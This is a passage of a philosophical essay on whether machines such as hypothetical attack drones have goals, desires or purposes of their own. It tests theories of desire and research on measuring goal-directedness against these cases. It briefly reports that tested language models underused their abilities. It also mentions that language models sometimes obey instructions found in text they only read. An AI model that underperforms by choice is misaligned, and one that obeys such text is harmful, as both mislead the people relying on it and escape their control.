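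If someone crossed a trained drone's controls, it would in general go on issuing the wrong commands, because its network no longer changes. But if the engineers had crossed the controls in the simulator, training would have produced a different network, one that steered correctly. Kenton and colleagues therefore regard the training process as an agent but, in general, not the finished policy. They treat a thermostat the same way. It would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them.

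This seems to explain why the drone's behaviour fits its task so well. (Dennett held that people, too, owe their purposes to a process that designed them, evolution.) It is less convincing as an account of where the agency is. Human designers, who were already agents, do all of the adapting for the thermostat. The training program does adapt the drone's network without anyone choosing the individual corrections, but it finishes before the drone takes off, so the driver faces a policy that would not adapt.

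### Measuring goal-directedness in bits

Two of the people behind *Discovering Agents* later worked on a measure that avoids some of its problems. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the causal test gives only a yes or a no, and that the answer can depend on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. Their alternative, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), expresses how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision it works as follows:

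1. The observer chooses a goal and expresses it as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number.
2. For every level of success that the system could have, the observer finds the most random behaviour that achieves it. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond a certain degree of success. It gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility and β is the strength of the system's pull towards the goal. If β is 0, the behaviour is entirely random.
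3. The observer picks the β that best predicts what the system really does, takes the logarithm of the probability that it gives to each action taken, and averages these.
4. The observer subtracts the average for a random guess.

With *n* possible actions, the score is therefore the highest average of log₂ p(action) − log₂(1/*n*) that any β achieves.

Suppose a drone can move in four directions, of which one leads to the truck and the other three are equally useless. If it always takes the best direction, knowing its goal lets us predict every move with certainty, while a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. The score is then log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. If it takes the best direction 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, the score is 0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.1 + 2, or about 0.64 bits. If it chooses at random, the score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues use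 natural logarithms and the example of a mouse with two options. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time and scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, which is 0.28 out of 1 bit.

Under MEG, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, because the cheese is equally useful for predicting what each will do. MacDermott and colleagues note that the fleeing mouse's score could be made negative. The score also falls when a goal is easier to reach. In a test on a small grid, the best route to a single goal square scored 37.8, but the best route to a goal covering three squares scored 16.8. So many routes reach a large goal that reaching it is weak evidence of aiming at it. When the program searched for the best-fitting goal instead of using the official one, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the craft always made for the nearest goal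 squares, and a narrower goal described this better.

### Do language models try?

A low MEG score may mean that a system is incapable, not that it is indifferent to the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

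(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

If random stacking gives a 15 cm tower and a model is capable of building an 18 cm one, a model that builds a 17 cm tower scores two thirds, because it gained 2 cm of a possible 3 cm. A model can get full marks for a mediocre tower if it could not have built a better one.

The tasks used three to five simulated blocks. In the first, the model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, and could measure each block as often as it liked with an imprecise instrument. In the second, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. In the third, it also had to build these towers, although a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The fourth combined all of this. Everitt and colleagues tested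 the component skills separately and simulated how well a model would do if it used them fully.

The experimenters tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. They typically took too few measurements. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was only one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a perfect score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when the experimenters repeatedly knocked down a tower to see how often a model would rebuild it. In a further test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a prompt to "really go for it" improved the results somewhat and a discouraging prompt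 made them worse, but even with encouragement the model performed far below its full abilities.

These models are now several generations old, so we can infer little about current ones from their scores. The method is of more lasting interest because it treats a lack of effort as measurable without asking what the model feels. But it only measures effort toward the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, a model trained to keep its answers short may skip measurements because it is pursuing brevity. The skipped measurements would then reflect competing goals rather than a lack of motivation.

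In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a similar conflict. They had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B steer through grids towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys lead to progress in games. If so, an observer who considered only the goal in the prompt would have missed part of the cause of its behaviour.

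### Thermostats

Many philosophers think a theory is too permissive if it gives thermostats beliefs and desires. Dennett accepted this consequence. Orseau and colleagues report that he called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. They explain that it is a borderline case because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so neither description has an advantage. The stance does exclude some things. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. The homing drone is close to the thermostat, since its rule is as short as any statement of its goal. The rule also predicts the drone's behaviour better than the goal does once the signal is gone.

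Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, recommends the intentional stance as a way to describe AI systems without exaggerated philosophical claims, but also expects an agent to adapt robustly in a range of environments to achieve coherent goals. Ward regards the usefulness of the stance and this adaptability as essentially equivalent conditions. The thermostat seems to be a counterexample, since saying that it wants 20 degrees is mildly useful although it adapts to almost nothing.

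The formal measures are too strict in one respect. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a maze with no cheese. All routes are then equally good, so MEG can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about, and gives both a score of 0 for the goal of getting cheese. That is right for the wandering mouse, but it misses the searching mouse's goal, as it would miss the goal of a planning drone that spent an hour looking for a truck in an area without one.

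### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever someone types a line, it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block argued that all the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the conversations. A drone could work the same way, using a table that lists a steering command for every possible history of sensor readings, and it could behave exactly like the planning drone.

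Dennett replied that no such machine could exist. If the drone's sensor distinguished only ten readings, the table would need 10⁸⁰ entries for the eightieth step alone, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that copes with so many situations must compute its responses in a way that needs less storage, so its behaviour is good evidence about how it works inside. I think Dennett is right about the evidence, but Block's argument was about what intelligence is, and a machine can be a counterexample even if no one could build it.

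The causal test can't detect the table either, because a complete table would include the right commands even for histories in which the controls suddenly worked backwards. Someone would have to look inside the machine to tell the difference.

Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct their model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurred but usually placed the goal within about two squares of its true position. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the model's map. Some of these matches must be chance, since there are only four possible moves. Still, they suggest that the model often failed because its map was inaccurate, and not because it had stopped pursuing the goal. Behaviour alone could not have shown this. The evidence that the maps guide the moves is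 weaker, because altering the activity in a single layer of the network did not change what the model did.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a machine can, in general, reveal its goals, because very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Their probes did no better than chance. But this is a much harder problem than reading a single network's activity while it works on a known task, as Arghal and colleagues did.

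### Whose list of goals?

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly object that the score depends on how the observer specifies the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be seeking this piece of cheese, any cheese, protein, or relief from hunger. Adding detail produces more candidate goals, and the behaviour seen so far may fit them all. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective, measurable property, and that a score only shows how well a model fits a system.

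MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this. If the observer allows goals about the system's own actions, any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score, since it can count as wanting to do exactly what it does. If the observer leaves out what the system is actually pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. They therefore treat the score as evidence from a chosen set of variables, and a low score as a lack of evidence.

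The scores depend on which goals the observer lists, but they aren't arbitrary. Once the list is fixed, the drone's behaviour determines the scores, so two observers with the same list and the same data will agree. They can also design trials in which the listed goals predict different behaviour, such as placing a red truck next to a green tractor, but they can't show that the list is complete.

Knowing a system's goal is not always enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this with an imaginary medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects perfectly in its usual patients. Two different internal models of the world would fit everything anyone has observed. Then the AI meets patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at a certain level. In one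 model, the first treatment succeeds in 20 per cent of these patients and the second in 80 per cent. In the other, the figures are 80 and 40 per cent. The AI's goal is the same in both cases, but it would choose opposite treatments, and no record of its past choices shows which model it has.

Bellot and colleagues show that in other cases, past behaviour is enough to rule out some actions in a new setting but leaves several others open. This works best when the new conditions were already common in the old setting. Someone who has watched a drone only over open country may therefore know very little about what it will do in a town, even if "it wants the truck" has predicted its behaviour well so far.

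## What theories of desire require, tested on the four drones

An observer can predict a drone's flight well without knowing what in the drone determines its course. Philosophers who think that a desire is something in its holder, and not only a pattern in the holder's behavior, have to explain what it is. Many start from the *Humean theory of motivation*, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, which holds that every action needs both a belief and a desire. The woman who gets up at night for water would stay in bed if she didn't want any, and if she wanted water but didn't know about the kitchen tap, she would have no reason to go to the kitchen rather than the garden.

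### A shopper and a detective

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the shopper's list says butter and he buys margarine, he has bought the wrong thing, and changing the list won't fix that. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. A belief is like the detective's list because it should match the world, while a desire is like the shopper's list because it moves the person who has it to make the world match it. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*.

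Philosophers still disagree about what "direction of fit" literally means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). Some say that the world *ought* to match our desires, which is awkward to test on a drone. Michael Smith's 1987 version is easier to apply because it concerns only what beliefs and desires tend to do. Seeing that a light is on tends to end a person's belief that it is off, but a desire for it to be off tends to stay and disposes the person to switch it off.

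The planning drone passes this test. Suppose its memory contains "the truck is destroyed" twice, once in its record of what is where and once as its goal. When the camera shows the truck driving, the drone corrects the record but keeps the goal and searches for actions that would achieve it. The words are identical, so the record and the goal differ only in how the rest of the program uses them.

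Programmers have long built machines on this plan and call them belief-desire-intention agents. According to the survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), desires in such agents "represent the motivational state of the agent". But the label doesn't prove that the agent wants anything, since the program would run the same way if the file of desires were called "list 7". In *Whence Machine Volition?*, the computer scientist Robin Hill is suspicious of such labels. She grants that we know how to write a belief into a program as a formula, but asks how we could write in a desire, since changing the world to fit a desire takes execution and a program on paper executes nothing. This is a fair point about programs on paper, but a drone in flight is executing its program. She also asks how the goal got there in the first place, which is harder to answer.

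The homing drone's states are harder to separate into beliefs and desires. When its sensor reads "20 degrees left", the reading matches the world, as a belief should, and changes when the signal moves. But the same reading also turns the drone, as a desire would. Philosophers call a state with both directions of fit a "besire", a term used mainly to discuss whether moral judgements can move people to act on their own. The reading may be a very simple besire. Unlike a belief about where the kitchen tap is, which can help someone get a drink or rinse a cut, the reading can only steer the drone.

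In the trained drone, it is unclear where to draw the line between representing the world and evaluating it. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) point out that standard models of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) separate a representation of how things are from the reward function that evaluates them. They raise the possibility that the two are not separate in purposeful behaviour. This drone does not carry its reward function on board. It carries a network that reacts to images. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) compare such systems to fast, automatic human thinking because they respond without modelling what will happen next.

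The language-directed drone's instruction looks like a desire, and its reports look like beliefs. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, discusses a similar machine, a robot arm controlled by a vision-language model. She uses the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit's definition of an agent as something with states that depict how things are, "motivational states" that specify how it requires things to be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. The arm's motivational state is its task, for example "move the bowl to the sink". Dai thinks this definition tells us little about moral agency, but by its standard both the planning drone and the language-directed drone have motivational states. The two kinds of state are less securely separated in the language-directed drone, however. Its instruction and reports are all text, and language models sometimes obey instructions that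 appear in material they were only supposed to read, so a badly worded report could start to work as a desire.

### A disposition to act

Direction of fit suggests where to look for a desire, but theories differ on what else a desire needs. The most widely held theory, which is action-based, adds very little. Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get," and in the theory's simplest version, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. A woman who tends to stutter would then desire to stutter. Smith therefore defends a stricter condition, that someone who desires an outcome is disposed to take whatever actions he *believes* are likely to bring it about.

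The planning drone meets this condition if its predictions count as beliefs. It would have gone to the right of the hill if it had predicted that only that route led to the truck. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners which use a model to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Nobody trained the planning drone with rewards, but it searches ahead in the same way. The language-directed drone also meets the condition, as long as sensor reports keep reaching the model. The homing drone fails because it has no beliefs about what its turns will achieve. The trained drone may have something like such beliefs, but its designers can't identify any.

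Robert Stalnaker's version is easier to satisfy. For him, people desire an outcome if they tend to do things that would help to achieve it, supposing that their beliefs were true. He defines belief in turn by what one does to satisfy one's desires, so neither needs a separate part inside the machine. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *AI Wellbeing* that on such a view even a simple reinforcement learner could have beliefs. The trained drone meets Stalnaker's definition of desire, although we may not know whether its desire concerns trucks or green things. The homing drone meets it too. If the signal really is 20 degrees to the left, turning left will line the drone up with it, so on this view the drone desires to face the signal, but not to destroy a truck.

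Dennis Stampe raised an objection that also applies to Smith's version. A nervous tennis player's belief that serving a certain way will make him double-fault may cause him to serve that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will lead to a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Similarly, if the language-directed drone's model writes "I will probably miss the bridge" into its running record, that sentence could make the model more likely to continue with steps that miss the bridge. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid the problem by requiring that a desire have the *function* of producing the action, since a prediction of failure doesn't have the function of causing that failure.

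### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn described a man who tries to turn on every radio he sees that is off. He has only this disposition to act, and doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that the disposition is not a reflex, since it depends on his beliefs. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes that someone has wired them with explosives. He therefore meets Smith's original condition, yet it seems odd to say that he wants the radios on.

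Quinn's radio man is much like the planning drone, which also goes to great lengths for an outcome and gets nothing out of it. But philosophers disagree about what the man lacks. Scanlon says he sees nothing good about a radio being on. Smith, returning to the case in 2011, thought the man doesn't like the result. Smithies and Weiss say he doesn't feel attracted to turning radios on, which is different from liking the result, since someone can feel attracted to a retirement that will bore him. Quinn himself claimed only that the man's state gives him no reason to turn on a radio, and was "not at all sure" whether it was a desire.

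Smithies and Weiss go further and hold that our everyday concept of a desire includes its role in giving us reasons, so a state that gives no reasons is not a desire. A defender of the action-based theory can reject this premise and say that the man has a pointless desire. The radio case is stronger as an argument about reasons than about motivation, because everyone agrees that something moves the man to turn on the radios. Smithies and Weiss also recognise a wider class of motivational states that combine with representations to produce behaviour, in both conscious and unconscious creatures. So even if they are right about desire, the planning drone could have a state of this wider kind.

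Many theorists of welfare draw a related distinction between genuine desires, which do a person good when satisfied, and compulsions, which don't. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* considers several ways to separate the two and favours a pair of theories which suggest that AI systems can have genuine desires if they can have desires at all. If so, the radio man wouldn't give us a special reason to exclude machines.

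### The weather watchers

In Galen Strawson's counterexample, the weather watchers are intelligent, sentient creatures, "rooted to the ground, profoundly interested in the local weather" (quoted in Atheist Ethicist, 2018). They hope for sunshine but are incapable of any behaviour and have no dispositions to behave. If they nonetheless want the sun to come out, a disposition to act isn't necessary for desire.

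One reply is that they only wish for sunshine. Another is that they do have a disposition, because they would act if they could. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, objects that this stretches the notion of a disposition too far. By the same reasoning, he would now have a disposition to create universes, because he would create them if he became a suitable god. Strawson's own rule is that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning it into an agent. Otherwise, a heap of the right chemicals would have a disposition to applaud at the end of an opera, since it would applaud if someone assembled it into a music lover. Milligan doesn't think his objection applies to paralysis, because a paralysed person still has dispositions to try.

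A planning drone with its motors unplugged resembles the paralysed person, since it still searches for a route and sends commands that have no effect. To get closer to a weather watcher, we would have to remove the search as well. The drone would then contain only a record of how things are and a description of the truck destroyed, and the difference between them would never cause anything to happen. It is hard to see why anyone would call that description a desire. The weather watchers are convincing because Strawson gives them feelings. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees that they refute the action-based theory, but objects that Strawson barely argues for his positive claim that wanting is internally connected to pleasure and displeasure.

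### Pleasure

On the pleasure-based theory, someone desires an outcome if he is disposed to feel pleasure when the outcome seems to have come about and displeasure when it seems not to have. The weather watchers qualify and the radio man doesn't. Strawson also had a more general reason for the theory. He held that a state can't be about anything without consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire.

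Carolyn Morillo reached a similar view from neuroscience. She argued that a desire must explain action, and that dopamine release in the brain's reward system, together with belief, causes action. She took these releases of dopamine to be episodes of pleasure, and so concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. Other philosophers reply that dopamine release causes pleasure but isn't pleasure.

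The most serious objection is that the theory seems to get the explanation backwards. A football fan is pleased that her team won because she wanted it to win. If wanting it to win just is being set up to feel pleased when it does, her desire explains almost nothing about her pleasure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that someone could act purely out of duty, with a desire that moves him but gives him no pleasure.

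On this theory, a drone can have a desire only if it can feel pleasure, and the designs of the four drones give no more sign of pleasure than of felt urges. The language-directed drone could write that it would be delighted to find the truck, but this would be weak evidence, like its reply that it wanted to reach the truck.

### Seeming good

Stampe and, later, Graham Oddie compared desire to perception. On their view, to desire an outcome is for it to appear good to you, much as a face in a crowd can look like a famous politician's. This appearance is different from a belief that the outcome is good. Someone can believe that going to the dentist is good even if it doesn't seem at all attractive, but Stampe thought it inconsistent to claim to want something that doesn't seem good in any way.

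Scanlon explained desire in terms of reasons rather than goodness. Someone has a desire in his "directed-attention" sense if her attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in favour of an outcome. He offered this as a sufficient condition for a desire, not a full definition.

These theories have trouble explaining animals' desires. A rat surely wants to get away from a cat, but rats probably don't represent anything as good. If rats can have desires without representing anything as good, it is unclear why people can't.

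The planning drone scores each predicted result for closeness to the goal. If a result "seems good" to the drone only in the sense that it gets a high score and therefore steers the drone, Stampe's theory becomes the action-based theory in different words. Stampe meant something more by seeming good, and the planning drone, the homing drone and the trained drone all lack it.

The language-directed drone is harder to judge. It can list considerations in favour of destroying the truck, and its goal may affect which reports it attends to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe language agents (programs directed by a language model) that consult their goals when deciding whether to attend to a new observation. But the list may be just text that the drone was instructed to produce. The evidence would be better if deleting a consideration from the record changed what the drone did. Even then, the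 drone would have only something like Scanlon's judgement about reasons, which is not the same as an appearance of goodness.

### Learning from reward

Like Morillo, Timothy Schroeder looked for the common cause of the things we associate with desire and found it in the brain's reward system. But he identified desire with the learning that this system drives rather than with pleasure. He was developing Fred Dretske's idea that what someone desires determines which outcomes they learn from. In the later version by Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder, to desire something intrinsically, or for its own sake, is "to constitute P as a reward", where P is the thing desired.

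Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains the technical meaning of "reward" here. The system continuously compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected, and the difference is a learning signal. Arpaly and Schroeder's example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer whose partner smiles when he steps back at the right moment. Suppose his brain expected a reward of 2 and the smile is worth 5. The signal is +3, which makes him more likely to step back next time. If his brain moves its expectation halfway towards what it receives each time, it will next expect 3.5 and then 4.25, and the signal will shrink to 1.5 and then 0.75. Juan doesn't lose his desire as the signal shrinks, or when he falls asleep, because the desire is the way the system connects smiles to learning, whether or not it is currently learning anything.

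On this theory, Quinn's man doesn't desire to turn on radios, because as Quinn describes him, turning one on teaches him nothing. But Pober notes that we can imagine another man who is the same except that his brain does produce the learning signal. It isn't obvious that this second man wants the radios on either.

The planning drone has no desire on Schroeder's theory. It revises its record and its plans, but success doesn't reinforce anything in it. The homing drone never learns. The language-directed drone can record that a route failed and then avoid it. This is a kind of learning, but no reward signal drives the learning, and the model doesn't change.

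Whether the trained drone has desires depends on when we ask. If we count the network, the reward function and the training program as one system, that system used representations of hit trucks to drive reward-based learning. This is very nearly what Schroeder requires, so the system arguably desired to hit trucks until the designers froze the network. But the drone carries only the finished network, so it desires nothing, even though it would fly exactly as it did the day before the freeze.

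A drone that went on learning in flight would, by contrast, carry its own way of registering a hit, and each success or failure would change how it flew next time. If the designers left the learning program on board but switched it off, Schroeder might say that the drone's desire is like an anaesthetised person's, because the connections are still there. If they deleted the program, no connections would be left.

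Pober thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong half of the comparison. He identifies a desire with the system's *expectation* of reward. In one of his examples, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs until she politely tries one and loves it. If desire depends on how her reward system treats frog legs when she gets them, she seems to have wanted them all along, whereas on Pober's view she begins to want them only after the first bite. This difference may matter for the drone, because some training methods produce a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come. A drone that carried this network would have a better claim to a desire than one with only a policy.

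Schroeder's theory implies that switching off learning could end a desire without changing behaviour, which is hard to accept. A person who could no longer learn from reward, but who still went to the kitchen whenever she was thirsty, would seem to want water. The theory also implies that a creature could desire sunny days even if it couldn't act and felt nothing about the weather, as long as it learned from them in the right way. Schroeder can reply that science sometimes corrects our ideas about what a thing is, and that desire may turn out to be this kind of learning. That reply relies on a single mechanism underlying everything we associate with desire in people and other mammals. In drones, learning and steering can easily be separated, so it is less clear which of them we should call desire.

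### Several roles at once

Functional accounts allow for several of these features at once. For David Lewis, a desire is an inner state that plays enough of the roles we associate with desire. Those roles are to dispose its holder to act on beliefs about how to get something, to enjoy having it, to think it good and to notice whatever bears on it. *Desire* (Pettit 1998) describes a sparer functional account, which characterises desire by the role it plays together with belief and not by any feeling.

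The planning drone's goal plays the first of Lewis's roles well. It may also play the last, if the drone points its camera wherever its plan needs information, but it doesn't play the other two. The language-directed drone does somewhat better, since it can also state and use reasons for its goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a strong case that similar systems have beliefs and desires, using three conditions from Jerry Fodor: the states must have a meaning, they must cause things, and our commonsense generalisations about beliefs and desires must be largely true of them. Their example is a character in Smallville, a simulated town in which a language model directs each inhabitant. A sentence in the character's file set the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and the character spent a whole day visiting every resident, inviting them, asking what they would like to do, and working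 their suggestions into the plan.

The weakness of functional accounts is that they don't specify how many roles are "enough". Lewis's four roles go together in people, so we rarely have to decide, but in a machine we may find only two of them. Smithies and Weiss would add giving reasons to the list, and they would not accept any number of the other roles as a substitute.

| Theory | Homing drone | Planning drone | Trained drone | Language-directed drone |
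|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-based (Smith) | No, it has no beliefs about means | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if reports reach the model |
| Action-based (Stalnaker) | Yes, to face the signal | Yes | Yes, but for what is uncertain | Yes, if reports reach the model |
| Pleasure-based (Strawson, Morillo) | No sign of pleasure | No sign of pleasure | No sign of pleasure | Only its own words |
| Good-based (Stampe, Scanlon) | No | No, it only has a score | No | Doubtful |
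| Reward-based (Schroeder) | No | No, success reinforces nothing | Arguably in training, not in flight | No |
| Functional (Lewis) | No | Borderline | Weak candidate | Strongest candidate |

The theories aren't equally plausible, and they were all developed for people and animals, so we shouldn't decide whether a drone has desires by counting the results in its column. Someone who accepts Smith's theory should say that the planning drone desires to destroy the truck, whatever the other theories imply.

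### One target and nothing else

Even the planning drone's desire, if it has one, is odd, because nothing competes with it. We usually judge one desire stronger than another if its holder tends to act on it when only one of the two can be satisfied. If the planning drone has only one goal, we can't say whether it wants the truck badly or only slightly.

Suppose an engineer gives the drone a second goal, to come home intact. Let destroying the truck be worth 1, coming home without destroying it be worth *s*, and failing at both be worth 0. The drone can either go home for certain or attack, which destroys the truck with probability *p* and otherwise achieves neither goal. It attacks if *p* is greater than *s*. If we find that it switches from going home to attacking at *p* = 0.6, then *s* is 0.6, which measures how much it "cares" about coming home compared with destroying the truck. John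 von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that consistent preferences among gambles always determine relative strengths in this way. Quinn's radio man has priorities of this sort, since he stays out of the room with the explosives.

The trained drone may have a built-in trade-off. If its reward function deducted points for wasted fuel, it may have learned to give up long chases. But it can't decide that fuel matters more today than yesterday, unless its training covered days when fuel mattered more. In Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026), the neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav similarly doubts that a fixed policy could work for people in real life, because someone would have to work out in advance what to do for every combination of goals and circumstances. Even brushing one's teeth involves other goals and interruptions.

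Some robots do have shifting priorities. *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) describes a robot that learns to keep several internal drives in balance. An action earns more reward the more it reduces a drive, so its value depends on the robot's current needs. A drone built like this might interrupt a search to recharge and resume it later.

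*Desire homuncularism* implies that adding goals would not be enough to give a drone desires. The talk develops Dennett's late suggestion that real minds consist of parts that themselves care about things in simpler ways. It contrasts a stereotypical corporation, which still pursues profit when an employee is replaced, with a volunteer club, whose goals change with its members because they arise from what the members want. On this view, systems such as AlphaGo resemble the corporation, and their goals are "thin" and easy to fool. The planning drone's weighted goals would be thin in the same way, since no part of the drone cares about any of them. This may explain why people hesitate to say that such machines care about anything. It is less convincing as a condition on desire, because a man with a single obsession still wants what he is obsessed with.

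People also give up goals, and the planning drone can do so only in part. It drops "reach the bridge" when it learns that the truck has turned off, because reaching the bridge was only a means. It also stops searching once its record shows the truck destroyed, which fits a principle that Lauria and Deonna list among the dogmas about desire, that we can't desire what we think is already the case. But it can't decide, as the officer who launched it can, that the truck is no longer worth destroying. The officer wanted the truck destroyed only to cut off the enemy's supplies, so if a ceasefire begins an hour later, he no longer has a reason to want it destroyed. The language-directed drone might draw the same conclusion if a report mentioned the ceasefire. The planning drone would keep looking for the truck, because it stores the officer's means as its final goal and has no record of what that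 means was for.

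## Whether a built-in purpose can be the machine's own

The officer knows the purpose of destroying the truck, but the planning drone does not. An article in The Conversation uses the same difference to argue that robots don't have purposes. In its example, someone who hates cats, or who is fighting an outbreak of fleas, sends a robot with cat-recognition software into a house to find and kill a cat. According to the article, the robot "has no purpose, only a task", because it doesn't know why it is killing the cat.

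Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The drone pursues its target only because its makers and users chose that target.
2. A purpose that comes wholly from someone else is not one's own.
3. Motivation requires a purpose of one's own.
4. So the drone has no motivation.

If this argument is sound, it would rule out motivation even in a drone that had feelings, such as frustration whenever it lost track of a truck.

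The third premise is appealing because of cases like a conscript who digs a trench on a sergeant's orders. He may not care about the trench, but he does care about staying out of prison. People who pursue someone else's purpose usually do so for one of their own, and the drone has no further purpose behind its task. But the comparison can also support the view that the drone's purpose is its own. The conscript needs a further motive because the order alone doesn't move him, whereas the planning drone's stored goal directs its flight without one.

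### Serving a purpose and having one

In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas used a similar distinction to criticize the cybernetics of the 1940s, accusing Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow of confusing *serving* a purpose with *having* one. Feedback helps a target-seeking torpedo serve the purpose of whoever fires it, but doesn't give the torpedo a purpose of its own. Jonas thought only a being with needs, which for him meant a living thing, could have one.

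Jonas was right that the behavioural test can't show whose purpose it has detected. An observer who moves the ship and sees the torpedo turn learns which object the torpedo is tracking, but not whether hitting it matters to the torpedo or only to the navy. But the fact that the drone serves the officer's purpose doesn't prove that it has none of its own. A sheepdog serves the shepherd's purpose when it rounds up the flock, and it also plainly wants to chase the sheep.

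### Borrowed meaning

Philosophers make a parallel distinction between two kinds of *intentionality*, or aboutness. A map of Paris has *derived* intentionality, because it is about Paris only thanks to the people who make and use it. A thought about Paris supposedly has *original* intentionality, which doesn't come from anyone else. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality and denies that computers have it.

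In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) discusses a version of the distinction that the philosopher John Haugeland had discussed. Naive users of a computer that answers typed questions from an encyclopedia might think they were talking to somebody, but the machine would still be a tool whose only goal, answering correctly, came from us. A chess computer has the less servile goal of beating its user, but that goal seems borrowed too. Dennett calls this reasoning persuasive but "not really an argument".

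His main example is an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. It also accepts certain metal slugs, and only the intentions of its owners and users make this a mistake. Between 1966 and 1984 Panama minted quarter-balboas that such a machine can't distinguish from quarters. If a Panamanian bottler chose the machine for that reason, an American quarter would count as a slug. The inner state that used to mean "quarter" would now mean "quarter-balboa", even though nothing inside the machine had changed.

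The homing drone is just as easy to reassign. Suppose a mountain rescue team buys one, removes the weapon, and gives hikers transmitters that emit the signal it responds to. The reading that meant "truck to the left" now means "hiker to the left". Users have less freedom with the planning drone, because whatever its word "truck" stands for has to drive on roads and cross bridges, but the word could still stand for buses. So the drone's makers and users may determine both its goal and what that goal is about.

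### "It only does what it is programmed to do"

This objection is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything and could do only what we know how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him. He added that nobody can be certain that their own original work didn't simply grow from what their teachers taught them.

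The drones often do surprising things. For example, no engineer decided that the planning drone should go left round that particular hill. But the engineers did choose the end it was serving when it went left, and the argument from assigned purpose is about ends. An end also doesn't become the machine's own just because nobody chose it. A supermarket trolley with a bad wheel keeps veering left although nobody intended it to, and veering left is not the trolley's purpose.

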